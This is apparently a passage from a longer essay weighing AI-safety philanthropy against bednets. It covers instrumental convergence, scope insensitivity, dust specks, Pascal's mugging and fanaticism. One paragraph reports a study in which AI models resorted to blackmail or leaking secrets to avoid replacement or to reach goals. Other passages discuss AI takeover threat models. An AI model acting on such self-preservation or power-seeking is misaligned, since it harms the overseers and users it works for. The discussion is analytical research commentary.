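Donors and career advisers seldom use such estimates directly. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded in 2011, compares problems by their scale, by how neglected they are and by how tractable they are. In a version by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, these are three quantities that one multiplies to find the good that an extra dollar does:

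- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

The cosmic endowment makes the scale of any existential risk enormous. It is not a reason to rank AI above engineered pandemics, since both threaten the same future. AI ranked higher because the estimated probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe was higher, and because so few people were working on the risk.

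GiveWell's 2015 report *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* shows how small the field was. MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to distribute to researchers. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had prepared the report for its Open Philanthropy Project, which later became an independent funder and a major source of money for AI safety.

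Tractability was the weak factor. In 2011 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn answered that he knew little about its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. A funder can reasonably support such work if the stakes are high and almost nobody else is paying for it, but the same reasoning would excuse funding a good deal of useless research.

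When funding for a field grows a hundredfold, its neglectedness falls by a factor of a hundred. That drop makes almost no difference to the comparison with malaria if scale includes the whole future. 80,000 Hours kept AI at or near the top of its list while the field grew, and in 2025 it made helping the arrival of human-level AI go well its main focus. By then its advisers were relying heavily on the expectation that such AI would come soon, a reason that applies whether or not people ever leave the solar system.

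### If AI systems would not seek power

The case for AI also depends on takeover being reasonably likely. Salamon's argument that almost any goal leads to expansion is a form of the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which power and resources help with so many goals that very different agents will all seek them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences do not support a conclusion as strong as takeover. (He has separate objections to the arithmetic of the expected value.)

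Thorstad points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals, since agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. And an agent that pursues some power need not pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. The takeover argument depends on the strongest claim, that an agent will pursue that much power, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

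People usually support this claim by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He finds nothing close to this in the standard examples. One agent, trained in a game to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another, rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. These were very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on wider experience.

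Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. GPT-4o answered that it would not do this, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

This test is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer and still not act on it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic (2025) placed 16 leading models in simulated companies with access to email. When blackmail or leaking secrets was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve an assigned goal, models from every developer did one or the other at least some of the time. Some did so after stating in their reasoning that it was unethical. The scenarios were contrived, and blackmailing a manager is far less extreme than taking over the world, but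 they show that sophisticated models can put a goal above a moral rule that they can state.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim Thorstad criticizes, may also be stronger than the argument requires. It concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas the version of the argument Thorstad examines, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power on a large scale. Most people would not try to seize a country, but a few do, and if AI systems could copy themselves and outthink their opponents, one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. AI could also pose an existential threat without seeking power itself, because a small group of people could use obedient AI to make their own rule permanent.

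Someone who acts on expected value can rightly reply that an unproven danger may still have a probability well above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. But if the arguments for takeover fail, the 0.1% figure needs other support, and the size of the future cannot provide it, because the number of lives at stake is not evidence that anything threatens them. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who treats takeover as the natural result of intelligence plus a goal. It is less effective against someone who estimates the chance of takeover at, say, 2% from how systems behave in tests.

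### If nobody ever builds advanced AI

If humanity needs AI to settle space, never building it could also forfeit that future. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and in a 2023 interview he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He estimates that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live if humanity stayed on Earth, compared with 10³⁵ biological people in the reachable universe, but the larger number depends on machines that travel ahead of them. Humanity would also have to face every other danger without AI's help.

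The last point can even favour developing AI faster. *Differential technological development* builds a simple model from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and finds that speeding up AI could easily lower the total risk of extinction. The survey's median estimates for this century were 19% for extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. A rough calculation shows how speeding up could help. The other dangers account for about 14 percentage points over 92 years, or 0.15 a year. If safe AI would end them, getting it ten years sooner avoids 1.5 points of risk. Hurrying is then worthwhile unless it raises the risk from AI itself from 5% to more than 6.5%. The post stresses that other plausible inputs reverse the conclusion. Many current estimates of the risk from AI are well above 5%, so rushing could do more harm.

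This is an argument about timing, and it doesn't support the idea that a long delay would itself be a disaster. At Ord's rate, waiting a century would put only about one galaxy in 50 million out of reach. The greater danger is that a pause might never end, perhaps because the government strong enough to enforce it wanted to keep it. If a pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point to offset that danger.

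## Scope insensitivity and the case for trusting the multiplication

With 10²⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion lives. Almost everyone who hears this suspects a mistake. Some defenders of the cosmic-stakes argument reply that this suspicion is mistaken and comes from what psychologists call scope insensitivity, in which people's concern, or their willingness to pay, grows little when the number affected grows greatly. Yudkowsky popularized this reply, with the slogan "shut up and multiply", in blog posts in 2007 and 2008.

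### Birds, refugees and sick children

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to claim damages based partly on surveys of how much people would pay to protect wildlife they would never see, so it hired economists to test whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues report surveying 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They asked what people would pay for rules requiring covers on waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

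The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, according to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Scope Insensitivity*. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by 10%, and the economists found no statistically reliable increase. The first group offered four cents per bird, and the third offered less than a twentieth of a cent. William Desvousges, who led the work, later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

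The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained results like this by "prototypes". People who read about thousands of drowning birds picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, whatever the number, and how strongly they feel about that bird determines what they offer. Another explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of having done their duty, so they offer no more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment, and both may be true.

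People respond weakly to numbers even when human lives are at stake. In one survey Yudkowsky cites, the researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The risk became about 600 times as large, but willingness to pay only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. If the payment would have removed the whole risk for a year, the first amount implies a value of about $945,000 per life and the second about $6,300.

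Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that support for a health programme for Rwandan refugees was much higher when it would save 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 (41%) than when it would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000 (under 2%). They also asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. They took this as evidence that people perceive deaths roughly on a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase feels equally large. On such a scale, 10⁵⁸ lives would feel only about six times as important as the eight billion people alive today.

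The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll have argued that compassion can even shrink as numbers grow. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky quotes Slovic's account of an experiment in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either a group of eight sick children or one child from the group. The sum needed was the same, yet people gave far more for the single child. Västfjäll, Slovic and two colleagues reported in 2014 that the decline may begin with the second child.

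The evidence that concern shrinks as the number of victims grows is weaker than the evidence that it grows too slowly. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a related experiment, in which people had originally given more to one named hungry girl than to a cause described with statistics about millions. With about a thousand participants, they found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found that identifying a victim has a very small effect on average. But if people give the same amount for one girl as for millions, they are still ignoring the numbers.

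### The dispute over the surveys

Environmental economists had a practical reason to argue about the birds, since oil companies stood to pay damages based on such surveys. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, called the method "the wrong tool" for measuring losses to people who make no use of a resource. (Contingent valuation is the economists' name for asking people what they would pay.)

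Michael Hanemann, an economist who defended the method, pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds on the migration route. People who went by these shares would have seen a small loss in each case and might reasonably have offered similar sums.

People also have limited money. One reader of *Scope Insensitivity* commented that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000. For a very large problem, such a person might ask what a fair share would be if many others also contributed, and settle on $50, an amount that needn't grow with the number of swans. This explains well why nobody offers $8,000 for 200,000 birds, but not why people offered no more for 20,000 than for 2,000. It also doesn't explain the judgments about refugees, which cost the respondents nothing.

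Another possibility is that people have no settled value for the birds. In a companion experiment with 1,607 people, Desvousges and colleagues asked about reducing the damage from oil spills. People who named their own figure offered more to deal with small spills alone than to deal with all spills. Of those asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure went that high. Answers this unstable are poor evidence that people think 200,000 birds matter no more than 2,000, because people may just make up a number when asked.

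The US government appointed a panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to settle whether courts could use the surveys. The panel concluded in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) that well-run surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages. It wanted evidence that answers respond to the size of the loss, and tests for this, called "scope tests", became standard.

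Results since then have been mixed. In 2012 Desvousges and two co-authors reviewed 109 studies with scope tests and found more clear passes than clear failures, with many studies in between. But a survey passes if answers rise by any statistically detectable amount, even if a hundred times as many birds raises them by only a third. Other researchers have questioned the test itself, because some people prefer less of a thing, such as a few wolves in the forest rather than a great many.

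Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird study, suggested in 2010 that the design had been too demanding because each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare goods. Surveys that let people compare several levels of damage tend to find more sensitivity to scope. Similarly, Kogut and Ritov found that the advantage of the single child disappeared when people could compare the two appeals directly.

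This helps Yudkowsky's case, because people who see both numbers usually agree that saving more is better, so their considered judgment counts against their first reaction. It also limits how far he can take the research. The bird study does not directly explain why someone would reject the cosmic-stakes argument after comparing 10²⁴ future people with a child who has malaria, because that person has seen both sides.

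### Four hundred lives for certain

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to risk in *Circular Altruism*, which he posted on 22 January 2008. In *Feeling Moral*, a later version of the essay, he offers a choice between two ways of helping 500 people in danger:

1. Save 400 lives for certain.
2. Save all 500 with a probability of 90%, and nobody with a probability of 10%.

The gamble saves an expected 0.9 × 500 = 450 people, so he thinks we should take it. He writes that most people prefer to save 400 for certain. He then describes the same options by the deaths they involve. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Most people choose the gamble when the options are described this way.

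The pattern comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, published in 1981. They asked students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. The students' mistake, as a group, was to choose differently depending on the description. Neither choice was a failure to multiply, because both options had the same expected value.

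The reversal in Yudkowsky's example is limited as evidence in the same way. It shows that many people are inconsistent, but someone who picks the certain option under both descriptions is consistent and still saves fewer people on average. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to criticize this person.

He offers one based on repetition. If the choice came up a thousand times, the certain option would save 400,000 people and the gamble would save about 450,000, with almost no chance of doing worse. A rule for many choices should therefore favour the gamble. One obvious objection is that some choices come up only once, and humanity has only one future. If an effort to prevent extinction fails, there will be no later rounds in which successes could offset the failure.

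A better argument for gambling, even when the choice comes up only once, is based on what the 500 people would want. Suppose nobody yet knows which 100 would die under the certain option. Each person then has an 80% chance of living under that option and a 90% chance under the gamble, so all 500 would want us to gamble. It is less clear that this argument applies to people who will never exist if the effort fails, since they don't exist to want anything.

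*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends taking gambles at lower odds. Most of us would rather save five people if a coin lands heads than save one person for certain. If so, we should still prefer the gamble when a second coin must also land heads for either option to save anyone. The choice is then between a one-in-four chance of saving five and a one-in-two chance of saving one. The essay treats a small probability as a larger one with more conditions attached. Adding enough coins produces the tiny probabilities that raise the problem of fanaticism.

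Even in Yudkowsky's example, the right answer depends on what we multiply. He says that the value of saving a life does not fall as more lives are saved. But suppose the 500 are the last people on Earth, and 400 would be enough to repopulate it. The gamble now carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and someone who accepts the cosmic-stakes argument should save the 400.

### Adding up 10⁵⁰ lives

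The numbers in the experiments went no higher than the millions, and the birds and people in them were already alive and needed rescuing. The experiments do not show that 10⁵⁰ lives are worth 10⁴⁰ times as much as 10¹⁰ lives, or that creating a happy life is like saving one.

Yudkowsky argues for adding up value without relying on the experiments. He says the value of saving a child here cannot depend on how many other children are doing well on the far side of the planet. If it did, the eight sick children might really be worth less than one. Each additional life therefore adds as much value as the first, however many there are already. In *Whoever saves a single life*, he applies this to a philanthropist with $10 million, who can fund a cure for a disease that afflicts a hundred people or, with the same chance of success, a cure for another that kills 10,000. It is hard to defend choosing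 the first just because saving a hundred people already feels wonderful.

This argument is convincing for rescues but weaker for creating new lives, because some people value a long and varied human story more than the number of people in it. They can agree that every person alive deserves rescue equally and still think that the 10⁵⁰th happy life adds less than the first. Yudkowsky himself thinks that repeating the best experience forever would ruin the future. He could reply that repetition is bad only within one life, and that a new person's happiness is new to that person. This is a good reply on the total view, but surveys about birds can't show whether that view is right, because that is a question about value.

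Correct multiplication can still give the wrong answer if the probability is wrong. In the example with 500 people, Yudkowsky stipulates a 90% chance of success. The gamble beats the certain option only if that chance is above 80%, so overestimating it by more than ten percentage points would reverse the answer. Donors comparing AI safety with bednets have to estimate the probability themselves or rely on someone else's estimate. Salamon's estimate of how much a dollar lowers the risk was about 100,000 times that of Greaves and MacAskill. A huge number of lives can hide a bad estimate, since almost any probability times 10⁵⁰ gives a large expected value.

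Defenders can fairly answer that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who gives everything to malaria charities is also acting on a view, that AI safety work is very unlikely to help. And with 10¹⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate could be thousands of times too high and AI safety would still beat bednets. This is a good reply to doubts about precision, but a weaker one to the worry that the work might do harm.

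Feelings can also give unlikely outcomes too much weight. Yudkowsky notes that people don't reduce their emotional response enough when a probability is tiny, so anything we talk about seems worth considering. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a glorious future may therefore feel more important than it should. Yudkowsky has never thought that multiplication removes every difficulty, and he was troubled by Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward.

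### Torture and dust specks

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, posted on 30 October 2007, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between one person being horribly tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye, which irritates them for a moment and has no other effects. The number 3^^^3 equals a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. A tower of only four 3s equals 3 raised to the power of about 7.6 trillion, which is already far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

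He wrote that the answer was obvious but did not say what it was, and many readers chose the specks. He chose the torture, and later explained that whichever harm is multiplied by a number that large is worse.

A much smaller number of dust specks might be enough. *How bad is the torture option?*, a reply to the puzzle, assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and that each moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a dust speck. It counts 1.5 billion tortured moments, but that is the number of seconds in fifty years, so the count should be about 16 billion. With that correction, fifty years of torture is as bad as about 8 × 10¹⁵ dust specks, or a million for everyone now alive. The 524,288 figure comes from an arbitrary scale, but the reply's main point is that if torture is only finitely bad and specks add up, some number of specks must be worse.

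Those who deny this usually deny that small harms to different people add up to a large one. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues against them in small steps. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture. Boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. If we keep going, we reach an enormous number of people in mildly uncomfortable water. Each stage is worse than the one before, so the last must be worse than the first.

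Anyone who resists the conclusion must accept one of two claims. The first is that at some step a tiny drop in temperature matters more than a hundredfold rise in the number of victims. The second is that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. If someone's preferences run in a circle like this, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap and bring them back to where they started, three cents poorer. Both claims are unattractive, which is why some philosophers with no sympathy for utilitarianism also accept the conclusion.

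However, the argument gives no useful limit on the number of people needed. Going from 200 degrees down to 100 in steps of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, and multiplying by 100 each time requires 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ people. A population of 10⁵⁸ would be enough for only 29 steps, down to 199.71 degrees. Larger steps would need fewer people but would be easier to reject. Someone could accept everything Bentham's Bulldog says and still doubt that all the minor discomforts in the reachable universe would outweigh one case of torture.

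A commenter on the essay argues that dust specks and torture don't lie on a smooth scale of pain. The commenter says they activate different nerve fibres, and no number of specks triggers the brain's response to agony, just as no number of radio waves can knock an electron loose the way a single gamma ray can. This seems right about one brain, but the disagreement is about whether many mild pains in different people can together be worse than one terrible pain, and the physiology of a single nervous system doesn't decide that.

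Bentham's Bulldog also uses scope insensitivity to explain why people get the answer wrong. A billion years of torture feels much the same to us as a million, so we should put little trust in our feeling about a vast number of specks. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to picture all the specks and finds the total unimpressive. But many opponents of aggregation compare the victims one at a time instead of picturing a total. They notice that the tortured person has a terrible complaint and that nobody else has more than a trivial one. A poor sense of large numbers cannot have misled them, because their reasoning doesn't use the number. They may still be wrong, but showing that takes an argument like the one about hot water.

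*Knowing your argumentative limitations*, a response to *Circular Altruism*, makes the related point in its subtitle that one rationalist's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. That is, if adding up harms implies that we should choose the torture, one person accepts the implication and another decides that adding up harms must be a mistake. Yudkowsky admits that his side depends on intuitions too, and that there is nothing else to argue from. He trusts intuitions about what to aim for, such as saving more lives, over intuitions about how to get there, because experiments have so often shown the second kind to be inconsistent. The preference for the specks is harder to classify, since it could be a confusion about numbers or a view about what matters.

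The cosmic-stakes argument adds up whole lives, so accepting it doesn't require choosing the torture. Many people who would spare the torture victim still think it better to save five lives than one. But if we look at each person's prospects, AI safety work does resemble preventing the dust specks. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion raises each possible future person's chance of a good life by 0.001 percentage points. If a bednet costs about $5, their figures imply that one net in 800 saves a life, so a net raises the chance of survival for a child who sleeps under it by 0.125 percentage points. Someone who compares people one at a time would therefore favour the nets, however many future people there might be.

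## Tiny probabilities, enormous values and fanaticism

Someone who adds up lives as Yudkowsky recommends can multiply the number of lives at stake by even very small probabilities, as Bostrom did in two calculations in 2013.

The first uses the 10¹⁶ lives that he thought possible on Earth alone. A project that lowers existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point lowers it by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, so the project is worth a hundred million lives.

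The second calculation uses Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² digital lives. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. He then supposes that a project lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, which would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's own figure is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion given his inputs.

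The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because both numbers are vastly greater than a billion. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives, even a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁴¹ would be as good as saving a billion people for certain. A chance of 10⁻²⁰ is so small that if a billion people each made one attempt every second, the first success would take about 3,000 years on average. Yet if we go by expected value, a single attempt with that chance of preventing extinction is better than saving a billion people for certain.

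With the Earth-only figure, the reduction in risk has to be at least 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, to match a billion lives, which is a much less strange result. Bostrom adds that saving a billion people would also change existential risk, for better or worse, and that this effect would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives. He may be right even on the Earth-only figure, since it is easy to believe that the survival of a billion people would shift the risk by more than one in ten million.

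### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim gives him five dollars. That number is far larger than even the 3^^^3 in Yudkowsky's puzzle about dust specks. Nobody would believe the stranger, but to bring the expected number of deaths below one, the victim would have to put the chance of the threat being true below one in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky called the problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice.

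Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the reward. If Pascal thinks the mugger has one chance in 10¹⁵ of keeping his word, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth an expected thousand days. If Pascal lowers the chance to one in 10³⁰, a promise of 10³³ days is worth just as much. The mugger can always offset a lower probability by promising more days, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he goes by expected value.

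Bigger promises are less believable, but this protects Pascal only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, however large the promise becomes. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a reason to doubt that it does. When an analysis yields an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw may be much greater than that probability. So anyone who argues that the mugger has only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being honest should assign a probability greater than 10⁻³⁰ to a mistake in the argument.

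The cosmic-stakes argument has better evidence than the mugger's promise, since astronomers can count galaxies and the mugger has a motive to lie. But the calculation with 10⁻²⁰ also relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines the view behind such calculations precisely. According to fanaticism, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that

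a gamble that yields V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this, because V only has to be greater than v ÷ ε. If v is a billion lives and ε is 10⁻²⁰, any V above 10²⁹ lives is enough. The total view sets no upper limit, and Wilkinson notes that most rival views about the value of populations set none either. For example, on the view that average well-being is what counts, V can grow through longer and happier lives instead of more lives.

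In his own example, a donor has $2,000 that could buy bednets and certainly save one life. The money could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future and might be able to run infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the chance that the donation brings this about were one in 10¹⁰⁰, a donor who maximizes expected value should fund the research and let the person die of malaria.

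### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is difficult to simply reject fanaticism as absurd. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. This seems an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

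| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks better than keeping the ticket you have, but someone who makes all of them will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond:

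1. Accept every trade, and with them the conclusion that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism.
2. Refuse a trade somewhere along the way. At that point you turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny loss of probability. They call this timidity.
3. Say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Philosophers call this giving up transitivity.

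The argument has the same structure as the one about hot water and torture, with probability in place of pain. Beckstead and Thomas think this substitution makes the argument harder to reject. No boundary divides high and low probabilities into different kinds of thing, whereas someone might claim that such a boundary divides discomfort from agony at a certain temperature.

Refusing to trade a little probability for a much larger payoff has odd consequences even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose a raffle ticket gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person would not exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. The raffle can be improved in small steps. In the first, a winning ticket starts a machine that saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people when it fails. That is surely better than the original. In the next, the machine saves 100,000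 people when it works and 998 when it fails. After a thousand such steps, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, which is a 9.9% chance of the kind the timid person refused. Refusing it therefore means rejecting at least one step, even though each step almost certainly saves ten times as many people if the ticket wins, and saves only one fewer if the machine fails.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

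Wilkinson thinks we should accept every trade. He puts little weight on the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes discredit treating 1% as zero, but they are weaker evidence against the judgment of someone who understands what 10⁻²⁰ means and still doesn't want to bet a billion lives on it.

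His main argument concerns the Indus Valley, where a large Bronze Age civilization lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. On the total view, the value of the world includes the lives of its people, and we know little about how good those lives were. Let B stand for their unknown value. You have to choose between a safe option, which adds v for certain, and a risky one, which adds an enormous V with probability ε. Neither affects the past. Suppose you reject fanaticism and hold that the risky option is no better than the safe one, however large V is. Wilkinson then reasons as follows:

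1. Consider the chance that the world's total value reaches some level u. The safe option helps only if B falls short of u by no more than v. The risky option helps if B falls short by any amount up to V and the gamble pays off.
2. If your uncertainty about B is spread widely enough, B is very unlikely to fall within the narrow band just below u. The risky option then gives a better chance of reaching u, and with a suitable B and a large enough V this is true for every u.
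3. An option with a better chance of reaching every level of value is better. This principle, called stochastic dominance, is one that hardly anyone rejects. So you must choose the risky option after all.
4. Now imagine that you spend years on archaeology and discover the exact value of B. Whatever it is, it adds the same known amount to both options, so you go back to saying that the risky one is no better.

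You therefore know before doing the research that it would change your mind and what you would conclude, but you are not allowed to draw that conclusion until you have done it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

However, the uncertainty in step 2 has to be huge. In the case Wilkinson works out, its spread must be at least v ÷ ε. When a billion certain lives are weighed against a 10⁻²⁰ chance, that is 10²⁹ lives, far more than anyone's uncertainty about a Bronze Age valley. Wilkinson allows that we may know enough about ancient history to avoid the problem there. But the past is only an illustration, and we know far less about how many beings live in distant galaxies.

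*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives a more damaging reply by showing that fanatics face the same absurdity. If fanaticism is true, one can design a lottery with a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a much larger one, a 1/8 chance of a larger one still, and so on forever, with prizes that grow so fast that the lottery is better than any of them. If X and Y are two separate lotteries of this kind and Y's prizes are slightly better, then Y is better than X. But you know before Y is drawn that you will end up with a single finite prize, which is not better than X. So the fanatic too prefers an option while knowing that more information is certain to remove the preference. The principle that Wilkinson uses against his opponents is therefore inconsistent with his own conclusion.

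Russell also examines an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who show that timid views make the right choice here depend on what happens in galaxies we cannot affect, and think this strange. Russell replies that nobody who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks only the number of happy lives matters can completely rule out such dependence. Suppose a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and a lottery W creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. If distant events never mattered, having W both here and in a distant galaxy would be better than having X here and Y there.

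Now we add a coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, the numbers are swapped. The probabilities for X and Y are still the same, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Having X in one place and Y in the other is therefore the same as having W in both, and cannot be worse.

One can rebuild versions of both arguments on narrower principles, for instance by requiring distant events to be irrelevant only when each gamble has finitely many outcomes. But then it is unclear why distant events should be irrelevant for those gambles and not for others. Russell leaves open whether fanaticism is true, concluding that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

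Fanatics also have trouble with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and who are right. They could build a utopia, but as fanatics they would probably spend nearly everything searching for infinite value instead, and would continue as long as any doubt remained. In our situation, the best way to promote infinite value may be to help civilization survive and flourish, so a fanatic might act much like other longtermists. The fanatic's reasons would still be peculiar, because the main reason to prevent climate change would be that it might help someone, someday, to discover how to produce infinite value.

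### A limit on value

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to cap value. Forethought describes a version in which a future's value always rises with its total well-being, but more and more slowly, so that it never passes a limit. Suppose, for example, that N extra lives are worth N ÷ (N + 10¹²), which has a limit of 1. Saving a billion people is then worth about 0.001, while a 10⁻²⁰ chance of even the best possible future is worth at most 10⁻²⁰, so Bostrom's second product is no longer large.

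The case for work on AI can still hold after this change. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵. If the future would otherwise be close to the limit, this reduction is worth almost 10⁻⁵. The same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 people, which is worth 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so AI safety does about 40 times as much good. But if we replace 10¹² in the formula with 10¹⁰, bednets do 2.5 times as much good as AI safety. The comparison therefore depends on how soon value levels off, which we can't learn from the formula.

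A ceiling on value also makes our choices depend on distant events. Suppose that aliens we will never meet have already lived 10²⁰ good lives. In the formula with 10¹², the world is so near the limit that saving a billion people adds only 10⁻¹⁹, and the best possible future would add at most 10⁻⁸. A chance of one in a hundred billion of that future would be worth as much as saving the billion people. Without the aliens, the chance would have to be one in a thousand. On this view, learning about the aliens makes us more willing to gamble with human lives, which it should not do.

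Beckstead and Thomas describe a further problem, which doesn't involve small probabilities. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take a person almost to the limit of value. A coin toss will give that person 10¹⁰ happy years on heads or an hour of misery on tails. You can raise the happy years to 10⁸⁰ by adding one second to the misery. If the extra years are worth almost nothing, that second outweighs them, even though the chance of getting them is 50%.

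### Ignoring small probabilities

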